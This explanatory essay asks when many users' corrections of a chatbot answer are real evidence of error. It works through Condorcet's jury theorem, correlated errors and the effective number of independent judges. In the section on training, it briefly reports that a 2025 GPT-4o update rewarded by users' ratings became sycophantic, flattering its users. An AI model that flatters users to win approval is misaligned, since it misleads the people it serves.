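# When many users' corrections of an AI system are strong evidence: Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated errors

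## What a pile of corrections can show

Users of AI chatbots often reply that an answer is wrong, and the same objection can arrive from thousands of conversations. A correction is such a reply, with or without a replacement answer. The company that runs the chatbot can gather the corrections of one answer and judge them together, as pooled corrections. Whether pooled corrections are good evidence that the system erred is a problem in probability. Its core is how far to trust the verdict of many people who may each be mistaken, a question mathematicians and philosophers have asked since the eighteenth century.

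Thousands of users can make the same mistaken correction. Suppose a chatbot says there is no seahorse emoji, and thousands of users reply that there is, because they remember a small one with a curled tail. Many people have this memory, but it is false. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), the seahorse has never been on the list of emoji approved by Unicode, the standards body, which declined a proposal for one in 2018. The early emoji sets on Japanese phones lacked one too.

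Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes an opposite case, a test by the magazine *Wired* hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. ChatGPT answered that no capture had taken place, so anyone who corrected it that day was right. Yet the two piles of corrections would look much the same to someone at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who looked at nothing else, because each would contain many confident people offering the same replacement answer.

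### Fact and taste

Both examples concern matters of fact, and what follows applies only to such questions, because evidence can show an error only where an answer can be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the one key condition on the questions these theorems cover is that some fact settles which answer is correct, independently of how people vote. Judgments of taste may not qualify, since they might only express what someone wants.

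Real feedback mixes corrections of errors with statements of preference. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Like a correction, the addition points out a shortcoming and supplies the remedy, but the original recipe was not false, and the next person to ask may want meat. Ten thousand such requests would be good evidence about what people like to eat, but no evidence of an error. The researchers used a language model to filter their feedback for points that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept a little under half.

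Even on questions of fact, two people can disagree while answering different questions. For example, the researcher Matt Sephton found a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Toshiba word processor, which are called "emoji" in its manual. So "has there ever been a seahorse emoji?" and "is there one on my phone?" have different answers, and a pool that mixes replies to both isn't evidence about either. The right answer can also depend on the date. A user who objected to "Maduro is president" in late 2025 was wrong, but a user who made the same objection two months later was right.

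### What the corrections are for

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how it will be used. The three main uses are starting a check, changing the answer, and training the model.

A check takes little effort, and OpenAI already uses users' corrections to choose what to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a set of conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. A new model responds to these conversations, and a second model with web access looks for errors in the responses. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous one on this set. That figure doesn't measure how often the users' flags were right, but this hardly matters for choosing test cases, because a mistaken flag leads only to one unnecessary test. The system card for OpenAI's later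 GPT-5.6 also has a section on cases flagged by users.

Changing the answer requires stronger evidence, since a mistaken change replaces a truth with a falsehood. An accurate correction can help a model repair a wrong answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 hard questions, planted four kinds of error in good answers to them, and asked two models to improve the results. The larger model repaired 95.6% of the answers when given a comment on the error and 86.3% without one. For the smaller model, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%. But these comments were sure to be right, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comment on it. The researchers also found large gains with feedback from real conversations (from 70% to 89% for the larger model), but they could measure only whether the revision did what the user had asked. A revision that followed a false correction would also have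 passed.

Training carries the most risk because it changes how the model responds to questions that nobody complained about. One method uses only whether users liked or disliked a response, and steers the model towards the kind they liked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) explores a method that also uses the content of the feedback, so that a user's request for more detail teaches the model to give more detail. Its subtitle describes such feedback as a noisy learning signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports a use of the first method, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong, but that the ratings in aggregate can favour agreeable responses. It believes this helped make the model flatter its users.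 OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after monitoring that also included user feedback.

One rule covers all three uses. Acting makes sense when the odds that the answer is wrong exceed the harm of acting on a right answer divided by the harm of leaving a wrong one alone. If a needless check does a hundredth as much harm as an uncorrected error, checking makes sense once the odds exceed 1 to 100. If changing a right answer does as much harm as missing an error, the odds have to be better than even to justify a change.

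### Odds, and what moves them

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone looks at the corrections, that an answer is wrong. If a chatbot gets 99 out of 100 questions of some kind right, the prior odds that its answer to such a question is wrong are 1 to 99.

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should shift those odds. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones, one objection has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the answer being wrong. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the new odds.

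Competence, written *p*, is the probability that a person judges a yes-or-no question correctly. Someone who gets two such questions in three right has a competence of 2/3. On some questions, nearly everyone's competence is close to 1. Gizmodo reported that when a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", it answered two. Nearly anyone can count the four e's, so a company hardly needs thousands of corrections to learn of that mistake.

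Two people's judgments are independent if, once the truth is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. Two strangers who each scroll through the emoji on their own phones come close to this. Before the truth is known, one competent person's objection does make another's more likely, because it raises the chance that the answer is wrong, but this link is compatible with independence.

People's judgments are correlated when they are right or wrong together more often than they would be if they were independent. Two people who correct an AI system because they watched the same video about the seahorse emoji have correlated judgments, even if they have never met.

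### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose 150 people objected to an answer. That would be three quarters of the people who saw it if 200 did, but almost none of them if a million did. To learn anything from the count, we need to know how many people saw the answer, how often people object to wrong answers, and how often they object to right ones.

Say that 2% of users object when an answer is wrong and 1% object when it is right, and that 10,000 conversations contained this answer. A wrong answer would then draw about 200 objections and a right one about 100. The 150 that arrived lie exactly halfway, so it is tempting to call the evidence a draw. The sum comes out differently. Each objection is twice as probable if the answer is wrong (0.02 against 0.01), so it doubles the odds of "wrong". Each silence is slightly less probable if the answer is wrong (0.98 against 0.99), so it lowers those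 odds by about 1%. With 150 objections and 9,850 silences, the likelihood ratio is

(0.02 / 0.01)¹⁵⁰ × (0.98 / 0.99)⁹⁸⁵⁰ ≈ (1.43 × 10⁴⁵) × (3.72 × 10⁻⁴⁴) ≈ 53

or 53 to 1 in favour of "wrong". With 140 objections the same sum gives about 1/21, which is 21 to 1 in favour of "right". The balance tips between 144 and 145. One silent user is very weak evidence, but there are 9,850 of them, and together they cancel nearly everything that the objections contribute.

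| Objections | People who saw the answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10,000 | 53 to 1 for "wrong" |
| 140 | 10,000 | 21 to 1 for "right" |
| 150 | 11,000 | about 480 to 1 for "right" |
| 200 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ to 1 for "wrong" |

The probability that the answer is wrong also depends on the prior odds. If the chatbot is right on 99 such questions in 100, a ratio of 53 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 53 to 99, a probability of about 35% that the answer is wrong. That is ample reason to check the answer, but not enough to change it unless leaving a wrong answer in place does about twice as much damage as replacing a right one.

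The 2% and 1% are invented, but rates like these could arise if each user has a competence p of 2/3 and 3% of those who think an answer is wrong tell the chatbot. Then 2% of users (two thirds of 3%) object to a wrong answer, and 1% (one third of 3%) object to a right one. The likelihood ratio of a single objection is p / (1 − p), which is 2. The share of people who speak up cancels out of that ratio, provided that those who are mistaken are as likely to speak up as those who are right. But that share still affects how much evidence each silence provides, so a company that misjudges it will misjudge the evidence as a whole. If the true rates were 2.2% and 1.1%, the same 150 objections among 10,000 users would favour "right" by about 490 to 1.

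Nobody has published rates of that precision for real chatbots. The nearest study, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), examines how often users stay silent when a conversation fails. It used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations that people held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% of them as failures of some kind, a category that includes plausible responses that missed what the user wanted as well as factual errors. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Many of the silent users had little chance to object, because 63% of all the conversations consisted of a single message. In the longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign from the user fell to 50%.

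Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the old single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but a single-message test gives users no later turn in which to complain. Their data also show that whether users speak up depends on the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken and are inclined to object. A rate of objection measured on programming questions would therefore be a poor guide to questions about medicine or history. The calculation also depends on how often people object to right answers, which a study of failures can't measure.

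The last row of the table is suspicious for a different reason. Two hundred objections are exactly what the example predicts for a wrong answer, and they yield odds of a hundred million billion to one. Hardly anyone should be that sure of anything because of 200 complaints. The odds are so high because the calculation assumes the conversations are independent, and so multiplies them together as if each were a separate test of the answer. The first two rows differ by ten objections, which shift the odds by a factor of more than a thousand. The calculation would treat those objections as ten separate tests even if the people who made them had all watched the same video that morning.

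The argument for counting corrections rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that when people judge independently and are right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But people share evidence, rumours and habits of thought, so their errors are correlated, and a larger crowd may only repeat the mistake of a smaller one. Philosophers also dispute whether someone who merely copies a correction adds any evidence for it.

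## The case for counting: Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785, in a book that applied probability to majority decisions. According to the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, Pierre-Simon Laplace first proved it formally in 1812, and scholars then forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it. Much of the modern interest in the theorem comes from people who ask whether democracies make good decisions, but the mathematics applies equally well to users who judge a chatbot's answer.

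In its modern form, the theorem concerns an odd number of people, *n*, who answer the same yes-or-no question. It assumes that their judgments are independent and that each person has the same probability of being right, called their competence *p*, which is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to have a correct majority, and the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as the group grows. For pooled corrections, the question is whether the chatbot's answer is wrong, and the voters are people who have seen it.

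Someone with a competence of 0.6 is not much more accurate than a coin flip, but the majority of 11 such people is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. List and Goodin (2001) calculated these figures in *Epistemic Democracy*, along with others for people who are barely more accurate than a coin flip.

| People in the group | Chance of a correct majority, p = 0.51 | Chance of a correct majority, p = 0.6 |
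|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1,001 | 0.74 | above 0.999 |

With 10,001 people, the chance that the majority is right also reaches about 0.98 at p = 0.51. So a larger crowd can make up for weaker judgment, but if each person's advantage over a coin flip is a tenth as large, the crowd has to be about a hundred times as big.

### Why the majority improves

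The law of large numbers explains why the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Each judgment is like the toss of a coin that lands on the truth with probability *p*. With more tosses, the share that land on the truth tends to get closer to *p*. Since *p* is above one half, the majority is right once that share is close enough to *p*.

The share of people who are right typically differs from *p* by about one standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 101 people with a competence of 0.6, that is about 0.049. The majority errs only if the share falls from the expected 0.6 to below 0.5, a drop of about two standard deviations, which happens roughly one time in fifty. For 10,001 people, the same drop is about twenty standard deviations and practically never happens.

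This argument covers very large groups, but it doesn't show that every increase in size helps. When people are added two at a time, so that the number stays odd, the two newcomers can change the result only if the existing group is split by a single vote and both of them side with its minority. They overturn a correct majority if both are wrong, and a mistaken one if both are right. The second case is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the first, so adding them helps whenever *p* is above one half. For example, a single person with a competence of 0.6 is right 60% of the time. Two more people with the same competence overturn a correct judgment with probability 0.6 × 0.4², or 9.6%, and a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.6², or 14.4%. The majority of three is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

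### What a margin is worth

All of these percentages apply before anyone has voted. A company that already has the votes can also use the margin, because a lopsided vote is stronger evidence than a close one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of a person consulting 14 AI advisers, each with a competence of 0.7. Before the advisers answer, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If they then split 8 to 6, the chance falls to 84.5%.

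To see where such figures come from, suppose that *h* people judge an answer to be wrong and *k* people judge it to be right. If the answer really is wrong, then *h* people are correct and *k* are mistaken, and the probability of those votes is pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If the answer is right, the probability is (1 − p)ʰpᵏ. The likelihood ratio is the first expression divided by the second:

pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ / ((1 − p)ʰpᵏ) = (p / (1 − p))ᵈ

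where *d* is the margin, h − k. If the prior odds were even, this is also the posterior odds that the answer is wrong.

At p = 0.6, each vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a margin of 10 gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The formula doesn't include the total number of votes, so a vote of 10 to 0 and a vote of 505 to 495 are equally good evidence. Two opposite votes cancel because the pair has the same probability, p(1 − p), whether the answer is right or wrong. The larger group contains 495 such pairs, which leaves 10 votes.

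Condorcet knew this formula for even prior odds. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, extended it to any prior odds and drew out its strange consequences. For example, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. On these assumptions, a court that wants to be sure before it convicts should require a fixed margin rather than a fixed proportion such as two thirds.

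### When the total matters after all

Few people would trust a vote of 505 to 495 as much as a unanimous vote of ten, and with good reason. A thousand voters with a competence of 0.6 should split about 600 to 400, and 505 to 495 is about six standard deviations away from that. Anyone who sees such a close split should suspect that the voters' competence isn't 0.6. Most likely the question is hard and the voters are close to guessing.

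Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, quantified this suspicion. They start with even prior odds, treat every competence between one half and 1 as equally likely, and estimate the group's competence from the vote itself. A unanimous vote of ten people then makes the verdict 99.95% likely to be correct. A vote of 56 to 44 has a larger margin, but its verdict is only 88.39% likely to be correct. For 505 to 495, which has the same margin as the unanimous vote, the figure is about 62%. So the margin is enough only if the company already knows how competent its users are, for example from earlier questions of the same kind that it has checked. If it has to estimate their competence from the vote alone, the proportion matters too.

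The margin formula also assumes that people are as good at recognising wrong answers as right ones. Suppose instead that they recognise 60% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. A vote that the answer is wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, in favour of an error, while a vote that it is right has a ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, against one. Opposite votes no longer cancel, so the total number of votes matters as well as the margin, as List points out. In this example, the evidence favours an error once about 39% of voters report one. A minority is enough because only about 20% would report an error if the answer were right.

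Chatbot conversations are an extreme case of this imbalance. In the example of the 10,000 conversations, the evidence favoured the 150 objectors, although they would have lost by 9,700 votes if each silence had counted as a full vote for the answer. The margin formula should therefore include only people who have stated a view. A company could get such votes by asking a random sample of users whether the answer they received was correct.

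### Overturning a trusted answer

Suppose again that the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the chatbot's answer. An error becomes more likely than not when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99. At p = 0.6, a margin of 12 votes is enough, since 1.5¹² is about 130. At p = 0.51, each vote multiplies the odds by only about 1.04, so the margin has to be at least 115.

The table gives the margins that List calculated for several levels of competence. Its last column adds the number of people it would take, on average, to produce the smaller of the two if the answer were wrong.

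| Competence | Margin for an error to be more likely than not | Margin for an error to be 99% likely | People who would typically produce the smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 115 | 230 | 5,750 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 46 | 230 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 23 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the assumptions hold, sixty mediocre judges are typically enough to make an answer that started with 99 to 1 odds of being right more likely wrong than right, and about twice as many make it 99% likely to be wrong. A few thousand judges can do the same even if each is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

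### People who differ, and questions with many answers

Users differ in competence. A pharmacist will answer a question about drug doses better than a schoolchild. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability that the majority is right still approaches certainty as the group grows if average competence is above one half, even if many individuals fall below that. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, worked out exactly which mixtures of competence produce this result.

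But a larger group is no longer always better. Take one person with a competence of 0.9 and add two with a competence of 0.6. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two newcomers can outvote the expert. A company that knew who the expert was should just ask the expert. If it doesn't know, the fair comparison is with a randomly chosen member of the group, who would be right 70% of the time. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) shows more generally that the majority beats a randomly chosen member if everyone in the group is right more than half the time.

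Weighted votes are better still. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that the best rule gives more weight to more competent people, and a negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. The ideal weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is about 2.2 for the expert and 0.4 for each of the others, so the expert prevails even when both of the others disagree.

Many corrections also include a replacement answer, so users may be choosing among several answers. List and Goodin proved that if each person is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely to get the most votes, and its chance of doing so tends to 1 as the group grows. This can hold even when each person's chance of being right is far below one half. In one of their examples with five options, people choose the right answer 30% of the time, three of the wrong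 answers 20% of the time each, and the last one 10% of the time. The right answer gets the most votes in 65% of groups of 51 people and in 98% of groups of 301.

A version of the margin formula also works here. Suppose there are four possible answers, and people give the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Each vote for the first answer then doubles its odds against the second, each vote for the second halves them, and votes for the other two don't change them. A lead of 10 votes favours the leading answer over the runner-up by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, even though most voters are wrong.

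The result fails when one wrong answer is especially tempting. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) describes a choice among four options in which 30% of people pick the right one, 40% pick the same wrong one, and the rest divide equally between the other two. These people do better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, but in a large crowd the most popular wrong answer wins. This might happen with a famous misquotation, if more people remember the popular wording than the real one. Users can also agree that an answer is wrong without agreeing on what should replace it. Their corrections might then justify withdrawing the answer, but not adopting any of the replacements.

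### The optimist's case for user corrections

An optimist can use these results to make a strong case for counting corrections. A popular chatbot may give the same answer in tens of thousands of conversations, so the users who see it can form a crowd large enough for even a competence of 0.51 to be useful, and larger than any company could pay to review one answer.

Users also come to the answer from different situations. People who rely on different information and reason in different ways are less likely to make the same mistake, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats independence as the form that diversity takes in these theorems. Suppose a chatbot recommends a command that a software library dropped in its latest version. If a student, a bank's engineer and several hundred other programmers each run the command on their own machines and get an error message, they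 have in effect run several hundred separate tests.

The theorem is most believable in a situation close to this one. The encyclopedia suggests that a crowd's accuracy could approach certainty, but that this may be possible only when each person judges from private evidence, as when doctors run separate tests on the same patient. Even then, something about the patient could skew every test, just as one faulty release of the library could make a correct command fail on every machine.

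Many users know things firsthand that a reviewer would have to look up, or couldn't look up at all. A resident knows that the bridge closed last week, and a novelist knows how her own book ends. On the day of Maduro's capture, anyone who had seen the news was a better judge of it than ChatGPT. Users who write corrections may also be more competent than the average user, if people tend to speak up about subjects they know.

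Finally, the conversations are private. A chatbot user normally sees the answer without seeing earlier complaints, whereas in a public comment thread the first few objections can sway everyone who arrives later. Privacy stops users from copying one another inside the chatbot, but their judgments still aren't independent if they all watched the same video beforehand.

### When the crowd is worse than a coin

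All of this depends on *p* being above one half. If *p* is below one half, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. When *p* is 0.4, the majority of 11 people is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Laplace warned in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that if the truth runs against established prejudice, so that each member of an assembly is more likely than not to err, the majority will probably be wrong, and there is more to fear from a large assembly than from a small one.

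The result of the margin formula also reverses when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, if 10 more users say the chatbot was wrong than say it was right, the likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1/58, so the corrections are good evidence that the chatbot was right.

Someone who knows nothing can match a coin by guessing, so to do worse, people need to have been misled, and they usually can't tell when that has happened. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that steady incompetence tends to correct itself, because people who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments. But this works only for people who learn how their past judgments turned out. Someone who falsely remembers a seahorse emoji has had no such feedback, and the memory feels like any other.

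The vote alone can't show whether people are right more or less than half the time. Goodin and Estlund observe that if a large crowd of independent voters splits 60 to 40, their competence must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. They suggest that a charitable observer could choose the higher figure, with more confidence the more lopsided the vote, since it is harder to believe that people are right only 30% of the time than 49.9% of the time. This charity would be a mistake for a widespread false memory. If nine in ten users insisted that a seahorse emoji exists, their competence would be close to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the lower figure would be correct.

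Adding more users can't make up for a company's uncertainty about whether their competence is above or below one half. Suppose the company is 90% confident that their competence on a question is 0.6, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.4, whether or not the chatbot's answer is right. A margin of 10 then has a likelihood ratio of about 8, compared with 58 if the company were certain of 0.6. Larger margins bring the ratio closer to 9 but never above it, because the odds that these users are more likely to be right than wrong are only 9 to 1. If the company initially put the odds that the chatbot's answer was right at 99 to 1, the chance that it is wrong rises to only about 8%, whether the margin is 50 or 50,000.

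## The case that shared causes limit the count

The cap of 9 to 1 came from the possibility that users are wrong about this question more often than they are right. That possibility exists to some degree for every question, because whatever misleads one person tends to mislead others, even if they have never met.

### How strangers make the same mistake

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists, in late 2007, whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to one another. The economists can still make the same mistake. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most sensible economists who read them will predict growth. If the economists all learned the same mistaken theory of how market prices move, they will all misread good figures the same way. Even weather that gives people headaches would correlate their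 errors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups such causes into shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, and shared circumstances that have no bearing on the question but affect how well people judge it. Each can produce mistaken corrections. Students who revise from a textbook with a misprinted date will object when a chatbot gives the right one. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks a door and may switch after the host opens a losing one. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but many people feel sure that it makes no difference, so they will object to the right answer. If a phone app cuts off the last line of an answer, phone users may complain that the chatbot left something out.

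The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in 1956. When two things occur together more often than chance would explain, and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the link between them disappears once we hold that cause fixed. If we know that a class used the misprinted textbook, we learn nothing more about the next student from one student's mistake. If we don't know which edition the class used, the first mistake makes the misprinted one more likely, so we should expect the next student to be wrong as well. For the same reason, common causes usually make people's errors coincide rather than cancel out.

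A shared habit can link the errors even of people who have no direct evidence about the question. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, people in central London judge whether the streets are wet in Windsor from the weather in London. They will usually be right, because the two places tend to have the same weather. When the weather differs, they will all be wrong, and asking another thousand Londoners won't correct the error.

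Franz Dietrich and Christian List formalised this idea as a theorem in 2004. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) summarises their result as showing that if everyone relies on the same few unreliable sources, even a very large population can't be more reliable than those sources. For example, a thousand people who study one witness statement can at best work out what an ideal reader would conclude from it, and that conclusion will be wrong if the witness is lying convincingly.

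### Dietrich's dilemma

The jury theorem assumes that people are competent and independent. Dietrich (2008) argued in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both assumptions.

He begins with an argument that seems to justify assuming both competence and independence, but it supports competence for a case drawn at random and independence for one particular case. A judge may go wrong when the evidence is misleading, but such cases are rare, so each judge is right more than half the time across all criminal cases. Within a particular case, the judges see the same witnesses and hear the same arguments, but once we take all of that as given, nothing remains to link one judge's vote to another's.

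If we hold fixed the particular question and everything that influences more than one person's answer to it, we can safely assume independence, because people's answers then differ only for private reasons, such as how well they slept. But we no longer know their competence. On the question about the seahorse emoji, it may be far below one half. The company would have to know whether the emoji exists to find that out, and then it wouldn't need the users.

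Suppose instead that the question is picked at random from all those users ask. The company can estimate people's competence on such questions by checking a sample, and may well find that it is above one half. But their judgments are no longer independent, because one person's mistake is a sign that the question is misleading.

Suppose a company finds that users judge 66% of audited answers correctly. It would be a mistake to then multiply the odds that a particular answer is wrong by 0.66/0.34 for every user who rejects it, because the 66% is an average over many questions and the multiplication is valid only with users' accuracy on that particular question. Checking users' accuracy on earlier questions of the same kind helps only if the company can tell which kinds of question mislead people.

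### A theorem with a ceiling

Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the problem by keeping independence for each particular question and accepting that competence varies between questions. People are right more than half the time on easy questions and less than half the time on misleading ones. The new theorem then needs only a tendency towards competence, which means that competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3, and 0.51 at least as common as 0.49.

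Under these assumptions, a larger group is still at least as likely as a smaller one to have a correct majority. Extra people improve the majority's accuracy on the easy questions, where competence is 0.7, by exactly as much as they reduce it on the misleading ones, where competence is 0.3. They therefore help overall, or at least do no harm, as long as the easy questions are at least as common as the misleading ones.

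But accuracy no longer tends to certainty. In a very large group the majority is right on every easy question and wrong on every misleading one, so its accuracy tends to

P(the question is easy) + ½ P(competence on it is exactly one half)

If economists face easy questions 80% of the time and misleading ones 20% of the time, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit of 80% as the group grows.

An average competence above one half isn't enough for this result. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of the questions are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with a competence of 0.49. One person is right 74% of the time, but the majority of 101 people is right only about 71% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 about 51%. Adding people barely helps on the easy questions, where one person is already almost sure to be right, and eventually makes the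 majority almost certain to be wrong on the misleading ones. The example violates the new assumption because half of the questions have a competence of 0.49 and none have a competence of 0.51.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education matters more than the classic theorem implies. Large crowds would not need educating if they were infallible anyway, but if their accuracy has a ceiling, raising it requires making fewer questions misleading. A chatbot could do this by showing its evidence. For example, a user who can look through the official emoji list can judge the answer about the seahorse much better.

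### One misleading question in ten

Suppose that 90% of questions are easy, with a competence of 0.7, and 10% are misleading, with a competence of 0.3. A person's average competence is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The table compares a group of such people with a group whose competence is 0.66 on every question and whose judgments are independent.

| People in the group | Chance of a correct majority, all questions alike | Chance of a correct majority, 10% misleading |
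|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10,001 | almost 1 | 0.90 |

Someone who tested only single users or groups of three would hardly notice the difference. With 101 people, the group with independent errors is wrong on fewer than one in a thousand questions, while the group whose errors share a cause is wrong on one in ten.

An accuracy of 90% is an average over all questions, including the many on which the crowd agrees with the chatbot. The company cares about the cases in which the crowd rejects the answer. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions, getting 9,900 right and 100 wrong, and a large random sample of users judges each answer. If 10% of the questions in both groups are misleading, the majority rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 990 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 rejections, or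 about 8%, are therefore correct.

Suppose the chatbot gets a share *e* of questions wrong, and a share *m* of questions mislead most people. If misleading questions are equally common among its right and wrong answers, the probability that an answer is wrong and a large majority rejects it is e(1 − m), and the probability that an answer is right and a large majority rejects it is (1 − e)m. A rejected answer is therefore more likely wrong than right only if *e* is larger than *m*, meaning the chatbot errs more often than the crowd is misled. As chatbots improve, the same crowd becomes weaker evidence against them. If the chatbot in the example made only 50 errors in 10,000, the share of rejections that were correct would fall to about 4%.

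Because the chatbot learned from human writing, it may also tend to be wrong where people are wrong. Suppose half of its 100 errors fall on misleading questions. The majority then accepts those 50 errors and rejects the other 50 along with 950 right answers, so only 5% of its rejections are correct. A chatbot's errors can instead fall mostly on questions that people get right. Most of ChatGPT's errors on the day of Maduro's capture would have concerned events that users could read about in the news, and on such questions *m* may be close to zero.

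This also lowers the odds of 10¹⁷ to 1 that 200 objections in 10,000 conversations seemed to provide. Suppose that one right answer in a thousand runs into a popular misconception, and that 2% of users then object to it, as they would to a wrong answer. Two hundred objections are then at most 1,000 times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is right. That is still good evidence. If the odds were 99 to 1 that the answer was right, the objections could make it about 10 times as likely to be wrong as right.

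### How many independent people a crowd is worth

The effective number is a common way to express the loss from shared causes. It is the number of independent people whose vote share would vary as much as the actual crowd's. It depends on *ρ*, the average correlation between two people's judgments, which is 0 if their judgments are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

To derive it, give each person a score of 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. One score has a variance of p(1 − p), and two people's scores have a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The share of people who are right is the average of *n* such scores. The variance of their sum contains *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by n². So the variance of the share is

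[n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) ρp(1 − p)] / n² = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For *k* independent people it would be p(1 − p)/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When *n* is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and *k* approaches 1/ρ.

| People | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
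| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 100 | 999 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people provide about as much evidence as ten independent people would, and a million provide hardly any more. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, uses the same example to argue that as a correlated group grows, each new member soon adds almost nothing.

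The formula is older than its use for juries. In the 1960s the statistician Leslie Kish made a factor of the form 1 + (n − 1)ρ, known as the design effect, standard in survey research. Surveys need it because interviewers often question several people in one neighbourhood, and neighbours resemble one another. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a group of experts who estimate a number with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent experts, that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be remarkably low, and that the value of consulting one more expert can fall quickly.

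The correlation in a crowd with common causes is the variance of its competence between questions divided by p(1 − p). In the example with one misleading question in ten, this is 0.0144/0.2244, or about 0.064, so the crowd never counts as more than about 16 independent people. Fifteen independent people with a competence of 0.66 would have a correct majority about 90% of the time, which happens to match the ceiling on the crowd's accuracy.

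In general, though, the effective number describes how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right. Suppose a crowd's competence is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half. The correlation is 0.12, almost twice as high as in the previous example, and the effective number never exceeds 8.3. Nine independent people with the same average competence, 0.75, would have a correct majority about 95% of the time. Yet the majority of 1,001 people from this crowd is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the vote share is close to 90% on the easier questions and 60% on the harder ones, and both are well above one half.

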